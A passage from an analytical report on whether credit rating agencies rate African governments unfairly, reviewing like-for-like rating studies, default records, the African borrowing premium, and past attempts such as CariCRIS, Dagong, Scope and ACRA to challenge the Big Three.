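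In a default test on the same table, African governments default half as often, which suggests that their ratings are too low, but the difference is only two defaults. If every government in the table had a 20 per cent chance of defaulting, a group of 20 would still have two or fewer defaults about one time in five.

Tests based on default rates are also unreliable if ratings affect whether countries default. The African Peer Review Mechanism argued that Moody's helped push Ghana into default by downgrading it. If that happens often, unfairly low ratings cause defaults that then make the ratings look fair.

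### Like-for-like tests

Moody's analysts score a country's institutions largely by judgement, and Ellis (2022), in *Are Sovereign Ratings Biased Against Africa?*, points out that they could hide a bias in those scores, knowingly or not. Ellis tried to avoid this governance problem by dropping every qualitative score and keeping only eight figures that Moody's lists in its method: four on the size, wealth and growth of the economy and four on public debt and interest. The figures came from the IMF and covered 122 countries, 21 of them African.

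Ellis then modelled Moody's ratings at the end of each year from 2016 to 2020 and added a variable marking the African countries. Its coefficient was slightly positive in all five years but never statistically significant, so African ratings were, if anything, a little higher than the model's other variables predicted.

This result is stronger because the test leaves out governance scores. African countries score worse on governance on average, so a test that ignores it should make their ratings look too low even if the agencies are perfectly fair, yet Ellis found no shortfall. With only 21 African countries, the test could still miss a small penalty. Ellis's disclaimer also lists Moody's among current or past employers, but other researchers can check the work because the ratings and the IMF figures are public.

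Lysenko did the same kind of test on S&P's ratings and included institutions as a factor. At the end of 2024 the median rating in sub-Saharan Africa was B-, 12.5 notches below the median for advanced economies. Lysenko used LASSO, which drops variables that add little to a prediction, and estimated how much of the gap each remaining factor explains.

| Factor | Notches of the 12.5-notch gap |
|---|---|
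| Income per head | about 3.5 |
| Quality of institutions | over 3 |
| Share of government debt in foreign currency | 1.4 |
| Interest payments as a share of revenue | 0.7 |

The rest comes from factors that are harder to separate, such as scarce foreign exchange and the lack of an internationally used currency. Lysenko notes that the breakdown is illustrative, because it multiplies each factor's estimated effect by the difference between two medians. Within the region, the reduction in ratings due to low income ranges from 1.5 notches for Mauritius to nearly 5 for Madagascar. Once the model included all the factors, Lysenko found no sign that S&P marked African governments up or down.

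Kapstein, Rexer and colleagues (2024), in *Penalties and Premiums in Sovereign Credit Ratings*, concluded that the agencies had rated African countries too highly. They averaged the Big Three's ratings of 95 countries between 2002 and 2019 and used LASSO to choose predictors from economic, political and repayment-history variables. The model explained about 90 per cent of the variation in ratings among countries it had not been fitted to. They then tested whether any of 24 characteristics, such as region, colonial history and membership of international clubs, predicted a higher or lower rating after controlling for the model's variables.

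| Group | Rating compared with what the facts predict, in notches |
|---|---|
| G7 members | 1.2 higher |
| European Union members | 1.1 higher |
| African countries | 0.9 higher |
| Latin American countries | 0.5 lower (not statistically significant) |
| East Asian and Pacific countries | 0.9 lower |
| Members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc | 1.2 lower |

The agencies do seem to favour rich Western countries, as African ministers say, but in these estimates the countries they disadvantage are in Asia. Kapstein and colleagues calculate that the extra 0.9 notch in African governments' ratings lowered their coupons by about 0.24 percentage points. They think over-optimistic early ratings helped Zambia and Ghana borrow too much.

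They also ran a market test, comparing a portfolio of bonds that their model rated investment grade with one chosen by the agencies' actual ratings. The model's portfolio earned 0.14 points more a year with slightly less risk, which suggests that the model's ratings measured risk better than the agencies' did. However, hardly any African bonds are near the investment-grade line, so the test gives little support to the African estimate.

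Kapstein and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in that estimate, which relies on the World Bank's governance scores. If those scores are too low for African countries, the model will predict ratings that are too low, and a real penalty will look smaller or even like a premium. Ratings may also be higher than the model predicts because analysts expect international lenders to rescue African governments, as they did with debt relief in the 2000s, in which case the higher ratings would be reasonable. Hidden debt distorts the comparison the other way. A model that relied on Senegal's published accounts would have predicted too high a rating, making the actual rating look harsher than it was.

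Ellis's test, which does not use the governance scores, shows no significant premium or penalty, so 0.9 notches looks like the upper end of what is plausible.

Not every like-for-like study agrees. Mutize and Nkhalamba's 2021 paper, included in Loussouarn and Vasse's review of the research, found that the agencies gave less weight to growth when they rated African countries, which tend to grow fast. Slapnik and Lončarski reported in 2023 that agencies' judgement systematically lowered ratings in emerging markets. Kapstein and colleagues mention a study by Fofack that found an African penalty, and attribute the difference between his result and theirs to their much larger set of controls.

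### Do agencies favour their own countries?

An agency might also be biased without singling out Africa, if it favors countries that resemble its own. *The Home Bias in Sovereign Ratings* (Fuchs and Gehring, 2017) tested this with ratings of 143 governments from nine agencies based in six countries. Ratings from the Big Three alone would not have been enough to distinguish a preference for the home country from a good opinion of the United States.

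They found that agencies rated their home country higher than its economic and political circumstances justified. Loussouarn and Vasse put the advantage at about one notch. Countries that were culturally similar to the home country, or that had borrowed heavily from its banks, also got higher ratings. The home country's advantage came mainly through similarity of language.

Later researchers have mostly found the same advantage for the United States and countries close to it. According to Loussouarn and Vasse, Yalta and Yalta (2018) found that the Big Three overrated the United States and countries with close economic or military ties to it, but found no significant penalty for any region. De Moor and colleagues (2018) found an advantage for countries close to the United States in culture, geography and trade, and for governments that spent more on lobbying there. Kapstein and colleagues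 found premiums for members of NATO and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but none for English-speaking countries, which doesn't fit Fuchs and Gehring's result on language.

If rating agencies favour countries close to the United States, African governments could lose out even if no one marks them down, because investors compare ratings. To estimate the effect, Loussouarn and Vasse built an index of closeness to the United States from nine indicators of politics, trade, investment, lobbying, language and religion. Advanced economies average 55 out of 100, Latin America 53, sub-Saharan Africa 34 and developing Asia 32. The index alone accounts for 20 per cent of the variation in ratings.

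That correlation doesn't control for other factors, and rich countries naturally trade and invest more with the United States. Regional averages for closeness also don't match the pattern of ratings. Developing Asia is slightly further from the United States than Africa is, yet its average rating is around BB, while Africa's is between B- and B. Latin America is almost as close as the advanced economies, but its ratings are similar to developing Asia's. Closeness might raise some governments' ratings by a notch at the top of the scale, but it can't explain why African ratings are lower than those of other developing regions.

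### Do African governments default less than their ratings imply?

Like-for-like tests use the agencies' general practice as the standard, so they can't detect a mistake that the agencies make everywhere. Loussouarn and Vasse used an outside standard, checking Fitch and S&P ratings from 1990 to 2023 against defaults. They left out Moody's because its scale has no grade for default, which makes it hard to determine when a default occurred.

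The table shows the share of governments worldwide that defaulted on foreign-currency debt within five years of holding each rating.

| Rating | Fitch | S&P |
|---|---|---|
| AAA and AA band | 0% | 0% |
| A band | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| BBB band | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| BB band | 1.4% | 3.5% |
| B band | 13.1% | 16.9% |
| CCC and below | 35.8% | 39.7% |

Lower ratings went with more defaults, apart from a tiny reversal at Fitch between the A and BBB bands, so the agencies are good at ranking the world's governments by risk. Highly rated governments sometimes defaulted too. Greece, for example, still had an A from both firms five years before it defaulted in 2012.

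Within the same rating band, sub-Saharan governments often had lower default rates than the world average, which is what African leaders would expect if the ratings were too harsh. Latin American governments had higher rates in almost every band. But there were only 51 defaults, and 12 of them were by Argentina, Belize and Ecuador, which raises the world average that African governments are compared with.

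Sub-Saharan Africa had nine defaults. By a rough calculation, this is too few to show whether its ratings are one notch too low. Based on S&P's default rates, each notch down the lower half of the scale multiplies the risk of default by roughly 1.3 to 1.7. If S&P had rated every African government one notch too low, African default rates would be a quarter to two-fifths lower than those of other governments with the same rating. Chance alone can produce much bigger differences, since a count of nine is compatible with an underlying average of anywhere from about four to about 17. Even this range is too narrow, because defaults cluster. Zambia, Ghana and Ethiopia, for example, defaulted within about three years of one another.

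The debt relief of the 1990s and 2000s also makes default rates hard to interpret. Several of the African governments that received it had no rating when they defaulted, so those defaults are missing from the count, but the agencies' methods still lower countries' ratings for them. A government could therefore enter the data with a rating that reflected its old default and a debt that creditors had just cut, and then default rarely for some years. Its rating would have been too low for a while, but because the agencies count old defaults for many years, not because of a view about Africa. Loussouarn and Vasse decline to draw a conclusion about bias from their default rates, which seems right.

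The South African website Polity quoted a Moody's representative as saying that the firm had studied 40 years of defaults and found "perfect alignment" between African governments and others with the same rating. Chatham House relies on the same research to argue that it is difficult to accuse the agencies of bias against Africa.

Moody's chose the right test, but "perfect" is a strong word for a comparison with so few African defaults. The data cover forty years, but most African governments got their first rating after 2000. Moody's ratings also measure expected loss, not just the chance of default. If lenders to African governments usually recovered more than lenders elsewhere, fairly rated African governments would default more often than others with the same rating, so equal default rates would suggest that African ratings were too low. If lenders to African governments recovered less,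 equal rates would suggest that the ratings were too high.

### The African premium

A government with a fair rating can still pay too much to borrow if investors charge it more than other governments with the same rating. This is price bias, as distinct from rating bias, in which the rating itself is too low. Gbohoui and colleagues, whose IMF paper is discussed below, mention that Kenya pays more than Bolivia, and South Africa more than Brazil, despite similar ratings.

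The largest widely cited estimate of the extra interest African governments pay is 2.9 percentage points, or $29 million a year on a $1 billion bond. Trade Treasury Payments' *Credit rating and restructuring disputes expose misalignment on Africa debt risks* credits the estimate to UNDP, which cited it, but it comes from a 2015 study by Olabisi and Stein. They compared bonds from 112 countries, issued between 2006 and 2014, and controlled for ratings, debt, trade and foreign reserves. Few African governments had sold a Eurobond before 2010, so the estimate rests on a small group of new issuers.

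Other estimates vary widely. Gueye and Sy (2015) found that estimated spreads for 19 sub-Saharan countries between 2000 and 2009 were 3.38 points below what the economic figures implied, which suggests investors were undercharging. Morsy and Moustafa (2020) studied 55 countries, 17 of them African, and concluded that investors treated African debt as a single category and overcharged for it.

*Sub-Saharan Africa's Risk Perception Premium* (Gbohoui, Ouedraogo and Some, 2023) is the most detailed study. In its sample of nearly 1,600 bonds sold between 2003 and 2021, sub-Saharan governments paid coupons 66 per cent higher than other governments. Most of that gap reflected their poor ratings. After controlling for ratings, the length and size of the bond and the date of sale, the gap was about 24 per cent. For a government that would otherwise pay 6 per cent, that adds 1.4 percentage points,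 around half of Olabisi and Stein's figure.

They then looked at spreads on bonds already in the market, using quarterly data for 87 countries, 13 of them sub-Saharan, and controlling for scores for economic, financial and political risk, past debt crises and global conditions. They describe the African premium as 0.5 per cent, but their model uses the logarithm of the spread, so the coefficient of 0.51 means that African spreads were about 67 per cent higher. Excluding advanced economies cuts the premium to about 26 per cent. This is the more useful figure because African governments compete for investors mainly with other emerging economies.

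### Does the premium vanish?

Gbohoui and colleagues suspected that investors were reacting to weaknesses that earlier studies had left out. They added four to their model: an undeveloped financial sector, secretive budgets, a large informal economy and poor regulation. When any one of these was included, the coefficient for Africa was no longer significant, and they concluded that the African premium vanishes. Chatham House accepts this finding and treats it as a reason for governments to fix those weaknesses.

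Each model also lets the new factor have a different effect in Africa than elsewhere. The African coefficient therefore measures the premium for an African country that scores zero on the new factor, such as one that publishes no budget information, instead of the average premium. To find the premium for a more realistic country, one has to add the factor's additional effect in Africa, multiplied by that country's score.

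The last column of this table does that for the values shown, which are illustrative, not averages. This assumes that the measures enter the model on their usual scales.

| Factor added | African coefficient (standard error) | Country used as an example | Premium over a similar country elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 (0.13) | Any | 67% |
| Financial development | 0.39 (0.47) | 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 | 16% |
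| Budget transparency | 0.04 (0.44) | 40 out of 100 | 47% |
| Informal economy | -0.70 (0.73) | 35% of GDP | -4% |
| Quality of regulation | -0.13 (0.25) | -0.5 on a scale from about -2.5 to 2.5 | 17% |
| All four | -1.82 (1.33) | All the values above | -30% |

Budget transparency alone explains little of the premium. The other three factors explain most or all of it, and with all four in the model the premium turns into a discount. These estimates are imprecise, with standard errors about two to ten times as large as in the first row, partly because data for the four factors are missing for many countries. The model with all four covers only 61 countries and half the original observations. Loss of significance in a smaller, noisier sample does not prove that the premium has gone, but most of the estimates do shrink.

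### Are the controls themselves shaped by outsiders?

Gbohoui and colleagues note that the regulation index "captures perceptions" of how well a government makes and carries out policy. The political risk scores in their basic model are also judgements, from a commercial provider that banks and investors use. If the people who produce these scores and the people who buy bonds share an unduly negative view of African governments, a regression would attribute the extra interest to poor regulation. The results would then show no premium, even though African taxpayers were still paying it.

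This also weakens the ratings tests that use governance scores. Fitch and Moody's use the World Bank's governance indicators in their own methods, so an error in the indicators would affect the ratings, and any test that controlled for the indicators would miss it. Nobody has shown that the indicators are too pessimistic about Africa. Ellis's result counts against a large effect on ratings, because African ratings were in line with the economic figures even without governance in the model. There is no equivalent test for bond prices.

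The other three factors depend less on opinion. The transparency index records whether a government has published eight budget documents, which anyone can verify. Estimates of the informal economy are uncertain but don't depend on investors' opinions of the country.

Financial development poses a different problem because weak development may be both a cause and a result of expensive borrowing. A government's rating effectively caps those of its banks, so a low rating makes it harder for banks to borrow abroad and grow. A study that controls for financial development may therefore leave out some of the harm it was trying to measure.

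Even if prejudice caused the whole premium, better ratings would not remove it, because the premium is by definition the part of the price that ratings don't explain. An African agency could reduce it only by giving investors information that existing ratings leave out.

### Levels, downgrades and upgrades

The evidence on rating levels doesn't support the claim that agencies rate countries lower for being African. Ellis, Lysenko, and Kapstein and colleagues each looked for such a penalty using different data and controls, and found none. The default record is too limited to rule out ratings that are a notch too high or too low.

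There is more uncertainty about the agencies' rules. Lysenko estimates that low income per head lowers a typical sub-Saharan government's rating by 3.5 notches. Poorer countries do default more often, but they also have less revenue, smaller reserves and more debt in foreign currency, and the agencies already mark them down for these. Lysenko leaves open whether income still predicts default once the model includes the other variables. If it doesn't, the agencies are marking poor countries down twice for the same weaknesses, in Africa and everywhere else. Researchers have a better chance of answering this than of comparing regions, because they can use all 51 defaults and not just Africa's nine.

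Complaints about the speed of rating changes need different evidence. GlobalCapital's *African finance ministers call for homegrown rating agency, slam incumbents for bias* reports that the ministers say agencies are too quick to downgrade and too slow to upgrade. It cites a UNDP official's figures for 2023, when half of all sovereign downgrades were in Africa but only four of 43 upgrades. Africa has a little over a fifth of the world's rated countries, so its proportional share would have been about nine upgrades.

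Loussouarn and Vasse count rating changes from 1990 to 2023, which gives more evidence than a single year. Adding up their figures gives the share of years in which an agency changed a country's rating.

| | Sub-Saharan Africa | Latin America and the Caribbean | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downgrades, Fitch | 12.1% | 13.6% | 10.0% |
| Downgrades, Moody's | 17.6% | 11.4% | 9.2% |
| Downgrades, S&P | 14.7% | 16.6% | 10.6% |
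| Upgrades, Fitch | 8.4% | 14.7% | 11.8% |
| Upgrades, Moody's | 4.5% | 12.0% | 9.8% |
| Upgrades, S&P | 5.9% | 15.5% | 11.8% |

The evidence on downgrades is mixed. Moody's downgraded African governments almost twice as often as the world average. Fitch and S&P also downgraded them more often than average, but less often than they downgraded Latin American governments.

The pandemic is the ministers' best example. In 2020, 55 per cent of the rated countries in sub-Saharan Africa were downgraded by at least one of the firms, against 16 per cent of advanced economies, although advanced economies generally had deeper recessions and took on more debt. Rich countries can borrow in their own currencies to get through a recession, so the same shock does raise the risk of default more in Africa. But the agencies seem to have been more patient with the euro area's weaker economies than with African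 governments, keeping their ratings steady for years while debts built up and then cutting them fast.

None of these counts measures speed. A quick downgrade follows soon after a deterioration or goes further than the deterioration justifies, whereas frequent downgrades may simply reflect frequent bad news. Public debt in sub-Saharan Africa nearly doubled as a share of GDP between 2013 and 2022. If Kapstein and colleagues are right that the agencies started out too generous, some of the downgrades were also overdue corrections.

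The shortage of upgrades is clearer. All three firms upgraded African governments less often than the world average, and Moody's and S&P did so about half as often. Low ratings should make upgrades more likely, because a government rated B has far more room to rise than one rated AA.

Rising debt also explains part of this, since a government whose finances are getting worse does not merit an upgrade. Tennant, Tracey and King (2020) tried to compare comparable countries, and found that developing countries had to reach a higher standard of creditworthiness than advanced economies before the agencies would upgrade them. Ellis doubts that they accounted properly for the quality of institutions, and their result covers developing countries in general rather than African countries in particular. A proper test of the ministers' complaint would compare how long African and other governments with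 the same starting rating and the same improvement in their finances waited for an upgrade.

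## Earlier attempts to build alternatives to the Big Three

Over the past three decades, bankers, foundations and consultants in the Caribbean, Asia and Europe have tried to build rivals to the Big Three. Differences in funding don't explain which attempts succeeded. The Caribbean agency started with $3 million and still rates governments, while two proposed European agencies that each needed about a hundred times as much never opened.

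| Challenger | Founders and money | First ratings | Who accepted them | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CariCRIS (Caribbean, 2004) | Central banks, development banks and commercial banks; $3 million | Companies in 2005, governments in 2007 | Regulators in Jamaica, then Trinidad and Tobago | First profit after ten years; still rating |
| Dagong (China, 1994) | Private owners | Foreign governments from 2010 | Chinese regulators and investors | One-year ban in 2018; state control from 2019 |
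| Universal Credit Rating Group (Hong Kong, 2013) | Dagong, with one Russian and one US agency | None that investors relied on | No major regulator | Came to nothing |
| ARC Ratings (2013) | Agencies from Portugal, India, South Africa, Malaysia and Brazil | Inherited from the Portuguese member, founded in 1988 | EU and UK regulators | Partnership ended in 2015; the firm survives |
| European agency (2011) | Roland Berger, a consultancy; needed €300 million | None | Nobody | Abandoned in 2013 |
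| INCRA (2012) | Two Bertelsmann foundations; needed $400 million | Five pilot ratings in 2012 | Nobody | Abandoned by 2015 |
| ACRA (Russia, 2015) | 27 Russian companies and banks; 3 billion roubles | 2016 | Russia's central bank | A leading agency in Russia |
| Scope (Germany, 2002) | Private investors | Companies and funds first, governments much later | EU regulators in 2011, the European Central Bank in 2023 | Still independent |
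| GCR (South Africa, 1996) | Offshoot of a US agency | Mainly companies and banks | African regulators and investors | Moody's owns all of it |

### One agency for the Caribbean

CariCRIS, short for Caribbean Information and Credit Rating Services, is the closest precedent for what the African Union wants, because many small states share it. The big agencies had largely passed over the region because its countries and companies were too small to justify the cost of rating them, according to the Multilateral Investment Fund's *Using Credit Ratings to Facilitate Financing for Caribbean SMEs*. The Fund, an arm of the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), put $300,000 into the new agency. Regional partners were to supply the other $2.7 million, according to the IDB's *Supporting the Establishment of a Caribbean Credit Rating Service*.

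The founders of the Caribbean agency CariCRIS hired CRISIL, India's largest rating agency, which S&P controls, and adopted its methods. CariCRIS opened in Trinidad in October 2004, published its first rating six months later and rated its first government in April 2007, according to its *Chairman's Report*.

CariCRIS then lost money for a decade. It made its first profit, $49,017, in the year to March 2015. By then its equity was down to $979,652, so unless shareholders had added money along the way, it had used up about two-thirds of its starting capital. Business has since improved. Medley's *Ratings agency comes to Kingston* (2021) gives revenue of $1.48 million and a profit of $210,500 for the year to March 2020, and CariCRIS's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) shows a pre-tax profit of $277,699. These are still tiny sums for an agency that had rated 196 borrowers since it opened. The central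 banks and development banks that owned shares were prepared to wait, whereas shareholders who wanted a return would probably have closed it long before 2015.

CariCRIS is more open than the Big Three about who decides its ratings. An outside committee decides them, and the 2015 report gives the members' names and careers, which the big agencies keep secret. The biographies show how small the region's financial world is. Three of the eight members sat on the boards of companies in the Republic or Sagicor groups, and CariCRIS has rated companies in both. Members must withdraw from any case in which they have an interest, but a shared agency for small states will keep facing such conflicts. The governor of Suriname's central bank sat on the CariCRIS board until August 2015, when he became the country's finance minister.

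Regulators brought CariCRIS much of its business. Jamaica's Financial Services Commission recognised the agency in 2008, and in 2012 Trinidad and Tobago's central bank approved its ratings for use in planned rules on insurers' capital. Medley reports that Jamaica's modernised financial laws made more use of ratings, which increased demand for CariCRIS's services. Rajack, writing as the agency's chief executive in *Pivotal role of credit ratings in emerging markets*, expects ratings to become compulsory for certain activities.

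Without such rules, lenders could ignore the agency. In one pilot, the Multilateral Investment Fund paid for ratings of 25 small businesses in Trinidad and Tobago, hoping that a bank would lend to them more readily. Nobody complained that the ratings were wrong, but they did not lead to more credit because the bank never built them into its lending decisions. The Fund's evaluators blamed a lack of commitment from the bank's staff at every level. For the next round, with 60 businesses, the Fund sought the banks' agreement first.

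### What happened when Barbados defaulted

CariCRIS uses a regional scale, which ranks borrowers only against others in the Caribbean, so its ratings look higher than S&P's for the same borrower. The Financial Services Commission's *Translation Matrix Long-Term Credit Rating* (2023) converts CariCRIS ratings for Jamaican insurers.

| CariCRIS | S&P equivalent in Jamaica |
|---|---|
| AAA | AAA to A- |
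| AA+ to AA- | BBB+ to BBB- |
| A+ to A- | BB+ to BB- |
| BBB+ to BBB- | B+ to B- |
| BB+ and below | CCC+ and below |

Governments can use regional ratings for publicity. In October 2023, Trinidad and Tobago's Ministry of Finance celebrated the country's CariAA rating and said it was higher than the ratings of Mexico and Colombia (*T&T's Credit strength and stability reaffirmed by rating agency CariCRIS*, 2023). CariCRIS's scale covers only the Caribbean, so it can't support that comparison without a conversion table.

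The agency's record on Barbados is the best available test of whether a nearer rater sees more than a distant one. In December 2013 CariCRIS cut the country's rating by two notches, after repeated cuts by S&P and Moody's over the previous two years (NationNews, *Credit rating down again*, 2013). In January 2018 it cut the rating by one more notch to CariBBB-, roughly a B- on Jamaica's table, but changed the outlook from negative to stable because it expected tourism projects to bring in foreign currency (NationNews, *CariCRIS cuts currency ratings*, 2018).

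The foreign agencies were more pessimistic about Barbados. Four months earlier, S&P Global Ratings' *Research Update* (2017) had put its foreign-currency rating at CCC+ and its local-currency rating at CCC, both with a negative outlook. Moody's had cut the country to Caa1 in April 2016, according to EMTA, an industry body for emerging-market debt traders, and cut it again in March 2017.

On 1 June 2018 Barbados said it would stop paying its foreign commercial creditors. It also disclosed large arrears missing from its published debt figures, which took public debt above 175 per cent of GDP. CariCRIS moved Barbados's rating to CariC- the next day (NationNews' *Another downgrade* (2018)). Barbados was the only government rated by S&P to default that year, according to S&P Global Ratings' *2018 Annual Sovereign Default and Rating Transition Study* (2019).

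The regional analysts were more optimistic about Barbados than the analysts in New York, and they were wrong. Hidden arrears only partly excuse the mistake, because S&P and Moody's used the same published debt figures and still expected trouble. Chatham House predicts that an African agency would also be more optimistic than the Big Three. Barbados fits that prediction, but it is only one case.

The mistake seems to have done the agency little harm. Jamaica's 2023 table still lists CariCRIS beside Moody's, Fitch and A.M. Best, and in April 2026 the agency was still rating Anguilla, a British territory with a small economy (CariCRIS, 2026).

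### Dagong and the plan for a universal agency

Dagong, a private firm founded in Beijing in 1994, had a far larger home market. It rated about a third of the renminbi debt sold in mainland China when it opened a Hong Kong subsidiary, according to FinanceAsia's *Dagong opens ratings business in Hong Kong*. The South China Morning Post reports that it became famous abroad for rating the United States below China. US borrowing costs didn't depend on Dagong's ratings, because buyers of US bonds had no reason to consult them.

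In 2012 Dagong announced the Universal Credit Rating Group, a Hong Kong-based joint venture with RusRating of Russia and Egan-Jones of the United States. Dagong's chief executive, Guan Jianzhong, said that "dozens" of smaller firms from more than 20 countries wanted to join, and he stressed that Dagong was privately owned, to calm fears of state interference (DW's *China launches ratings agency*). Richard Hainsworth, RusRating's founder and the group's chief executive, made much the same complaint as African ministers, telling Institutional Investor's *Credit Rating Upstart UCRG Takes Aim at Big Three* that having their offices in New York "has created a way of looking at the world" for the established agencies.

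At its launch in June 2013, the group promised the framework of a new rating system by 2020 and credit information on every economy by 2025, according to Daily FT's *Hong Kong-based credit rating agency launched to challenge 'Big Three'* (2013). Both dates have passed, and the Big Three remain as dominant as before. Dagong also set up a European joint venture, which planned to start with banks and insurers (AVCJ's *Mandarin Capital-backed Chinese credit rating JV to operate in Europe*). DW described one partner, Egan-Jones, as the fourth-largest US ratings group, but its record with Western investors did not carry over to the joint venture.

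In August 2018, during a wave of defaults that included companies with fairly high domestic ratings, two Chinese authorities stopped Dagong from rating new debt for a year (Caixin Global's *Major Chinese Credit Rating Firm Hit by Business Ban* (2018)). Dagong had sold consulting services to the companies it rated, a blatant case of the conflict of interest for which the issuer-pays model is usually criticised. It collected more than 120 million yuan in fees from 18 bond issuers, according to Yicai Global's *Dagong Global Bumped Up Bond Issuers Ratings for a Bonus, CSRC Charges*. It also required at least 26 issuers to buy its software before it would raise their ratings, according to Caixin Global's *State Firm Takes Over Disgraced Credit Rating Agency Dagong* (2019).

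China Reform Holdings, a state investment company, agreed in April 2019 to take 58 per cent of Dagong (Yicai Global's *Chinese State-Owned Firm Overtakes Smeared Dagong Global Credit Rating to Restructure*), which resumed issuing ratings that November. Even during the ban, Dagong was among the top three agencies in China by market share. The African Peer Review Mechanism cites Dagong as China's "own state-owned rating agency" in arguing for an African agency, but omits that the state took control only after the firm had disgraced itself.

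In 2013, South Africa's GCR and rating agencies from India, Malaysia and Brazil joined a small Portuguese firm that had been rating companies since 1988, and the partners renamed it ARC Ratings. This gave ARC a European base and access to local knowledge on four continents, but the partners gave up the consortium in 2015 in favour of a single main shareholder. ARC still operates in London as a small commercial agency, registered with both EU and UK regulators.

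### Two European plans and one European agency

European politicians also criticized the Big Three during the euro crisis. Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, called for a European agency but did not want a state to run it. In 2011 the consultancy Roland Berger proposed one and sought about 30 investors to contribute a total of €300 million. It could not find them, and the plan collapsed in 2013.

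The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, and its North American sister organisation proposed the International Non-Profit Credit Rating Agency (INCRA), which would charge issuers no fee. Governments, companies, foundations and private donors would pay $400 million into an endowment, and its income would cover running costs of $15 million to $25 million a year. That requires a return of roughly 4 to 6 per cent. The planned running costs were at least 15 times what CariCRIS spent in the year it first made a profit, though INCRA meant to rate large countries and to fund that work well.

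In November 2012 the foundations published trial ratings of Germany, France, Italy, Japan and Brazil. Besides the usual economic figures, they scored factors such as how well a government handles crises and whether it invests in education. Germany got top marks. Critics complained that the results were much like those of the established agencies, and by 2015 the project had too little support to continue.

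That criticism points to a problem every new rater faces. If its ratings match the Big Three's, investors gain nothing by reading them. If they differ, investors have to decide which ratings to trust, and only the Big Three have a track record they can check. INCRA sought money from donors to cover the years needed to build such a record, and Roland Berger sought it from investors.

Scope, a Berlin firm founded in 2002, survived those years on private money. It registered as a rating agency under EU rules in 2011, expanded from rating funds and companies to rating banks, and in 2016 bought Feri EuroRating, a German firm that already rated governments. In November 2023 the European Central Bank (ECB) agreed to use Scope's ratings when deciding which bonds are safe enough to accept as collateral for its loans to banks. Until then the ECB had approved only the Big Three and DBRS, which began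 in Toronto.

For the ECB to accept its ratings, an agency must already rate a minimum share of the euro area's eligible bonds in at least three of four categories, and must have come close to that level in each of the previous three years. But bond issuers have less reason to pay for a rating the ECB won't accept. Scope had to sell thousands of ratings without the ECB acceptance that many customers most wanted, and few firms have owners who will fund that. Scope took 21 years to win approval, even with a rich home market and plenty of political goodwill towards a European agency.

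Portugal shows how much the ECB's approval of a rating agency can matter to a government. When Portugal's rescue programme ended in 2014, the Big Three all rated it speculative grade, and only DBRS rated it investment grade. The ECB uses the best rating from an approved agency, so the DBRS rating kept Portuguese government bonds eligible as collateral and for the ECB's bond purchases until S&P raised its rating in September 2017. An investment-grade rating from Scope would not have had this effect, because the ECB had not approved Scope at the time.

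### Russia makes room for its own agency

Western sanctions in 2014 made Moscow wary of relying on US rating firms. A 2015 law required agencies to meet Russian rules and win accreditation from the central bank before their ratings would count in regulation. Twenty-seven large Russian companies and banks contributed equal shares of the 3 billion roubles (about $45 million) in starting capital for a domestic agency, the Analytical Credit Rating Agency (ACRA). ACRA began rating in 2016 and had issued more than 40 ratings by July 2017. Moody's left the domestic market that first year, and Fitch withdrew its ratings on Russia's national scale.

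Expert RA, an older Russian agency, accused ACRA of benefiting from state favour. The complaint was reasonable, but state favour did not make ACRA lenient, and some companies preferred Expert RA because they found ACRA too demanding. In January 2017 the state-controlled bank VTB refused to publish its ACRA rating, saying it was even lower than the "politicised" one from the Western agencies. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU banned agencies from rating Russian borrowers, and the Big Three withdrew their remaining Russian ratings.

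ACRA therefore got its market before it had any track record, and as a result its opinions matter mainly inside Russia. In 2024 it signed a cooperation agreement with CSCI Pengyuan, a Chinese agency, to help companies from each country borrow in the other. Its influence could not extend much further while Western investors were staying away.

### Why Moody's bought Africa's largest agency

Global Credit Ratings (GCR) began in Johannesburg in 1996 as the African arm of Duff & Phelps, a US agency that later merged with Fitch. It became the largest rating agency based in Africa, mostly by rating companies, banks and insurers that sell debt in local currencies.

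The Big Three's global scale is poorly suited to comparing borrowers within one country. In a country rated B, the cap set by the government's rating may leave a strong bank and a mediocre one both at B or B-, so a local pension fund choosing between them learns very little from the ratings. GCR's national scales compare borrowers within one country and spread them from AAA downwards, which helps the fund tell the two banks apart.

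Moody's bought a majority of GCR in 2022 and owned all of it by July 2024. According to the African Peer Review Mechanism, Moody's also has significant stakes in the West African Rating Agency and in Middle East Rating, an agency based in Egypt. The Mechanism calls these purchases "a huge setback" for anyone hoping to compete with the Big Three.

Moody's had commercial reasons to make the purchases even if it had no plan to stifle competition. A new agency in Lagos or Nairobi would need local licences, local clients and several years of ratings before anyone relied on it, and CariCRIS's ten years of losses suggest how expensive that is. GCR already had all three. It earned small fees in many small markets, but a large agency could offer its owners more than those fees justified because it could also sell its own services to GCR's clients. Local raters are cheap to buy until they have a good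 record, and the Big Three are the most likely buyers once they do.

Big Three agencies have also taken over local raters outside Africa. S&P controls CRISIL and Moody's controls ICRA, two of the largest agencies in India. A local rater can still make its own judgements after a sale, and GCR still rates Afreximbank well above the rating given by its parent, Moody's. But Moody's owns GCR's profits and has the final say over its future. The African raters that remain independent, such as Agusto in Nigeria and Sovereign Africa Ratings in South Africa, are much smaller.

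Shareholders can prevent a sale if they plan for it. CariCRIS spreads its shares among many institutions and limits the influence of each. S&P also has an indirect stake there through CRISIL, but could not take over unless central banks and development banks agreed to sell. The African Peer Review Mechanism's plan for AfCRA would include other pan-African rating agencies among the shareholders, which looks less attractive now that Moody's owns the largest one.

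### How a rater gets its first users

Borrowers pay for ratings that investors use. Investors mostly use raters that regulators recognise or that have a long record, and regulators want to see a record before they recognise an agency. A new agency therefore needs borrowers, investors or regulators to accept it before it has a long record.

Even in small countries, regulators make recognition easier for established agencies. The Central Bank of Trinidad and Tobago, in CariCRIS's home country, automatically recognises selected agencies that have the US designation. Any other agency must apply and satisfy the bank on six criteria, including credibility, or show that a comparable regulator has already approved it. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Eligibility Criteria* requires methods that the bank can validate against historical experience. The bank's *Recognition of ECAIs* lists four approved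 agencies: the Big Three and Capital Intelligence, a smaller firm.

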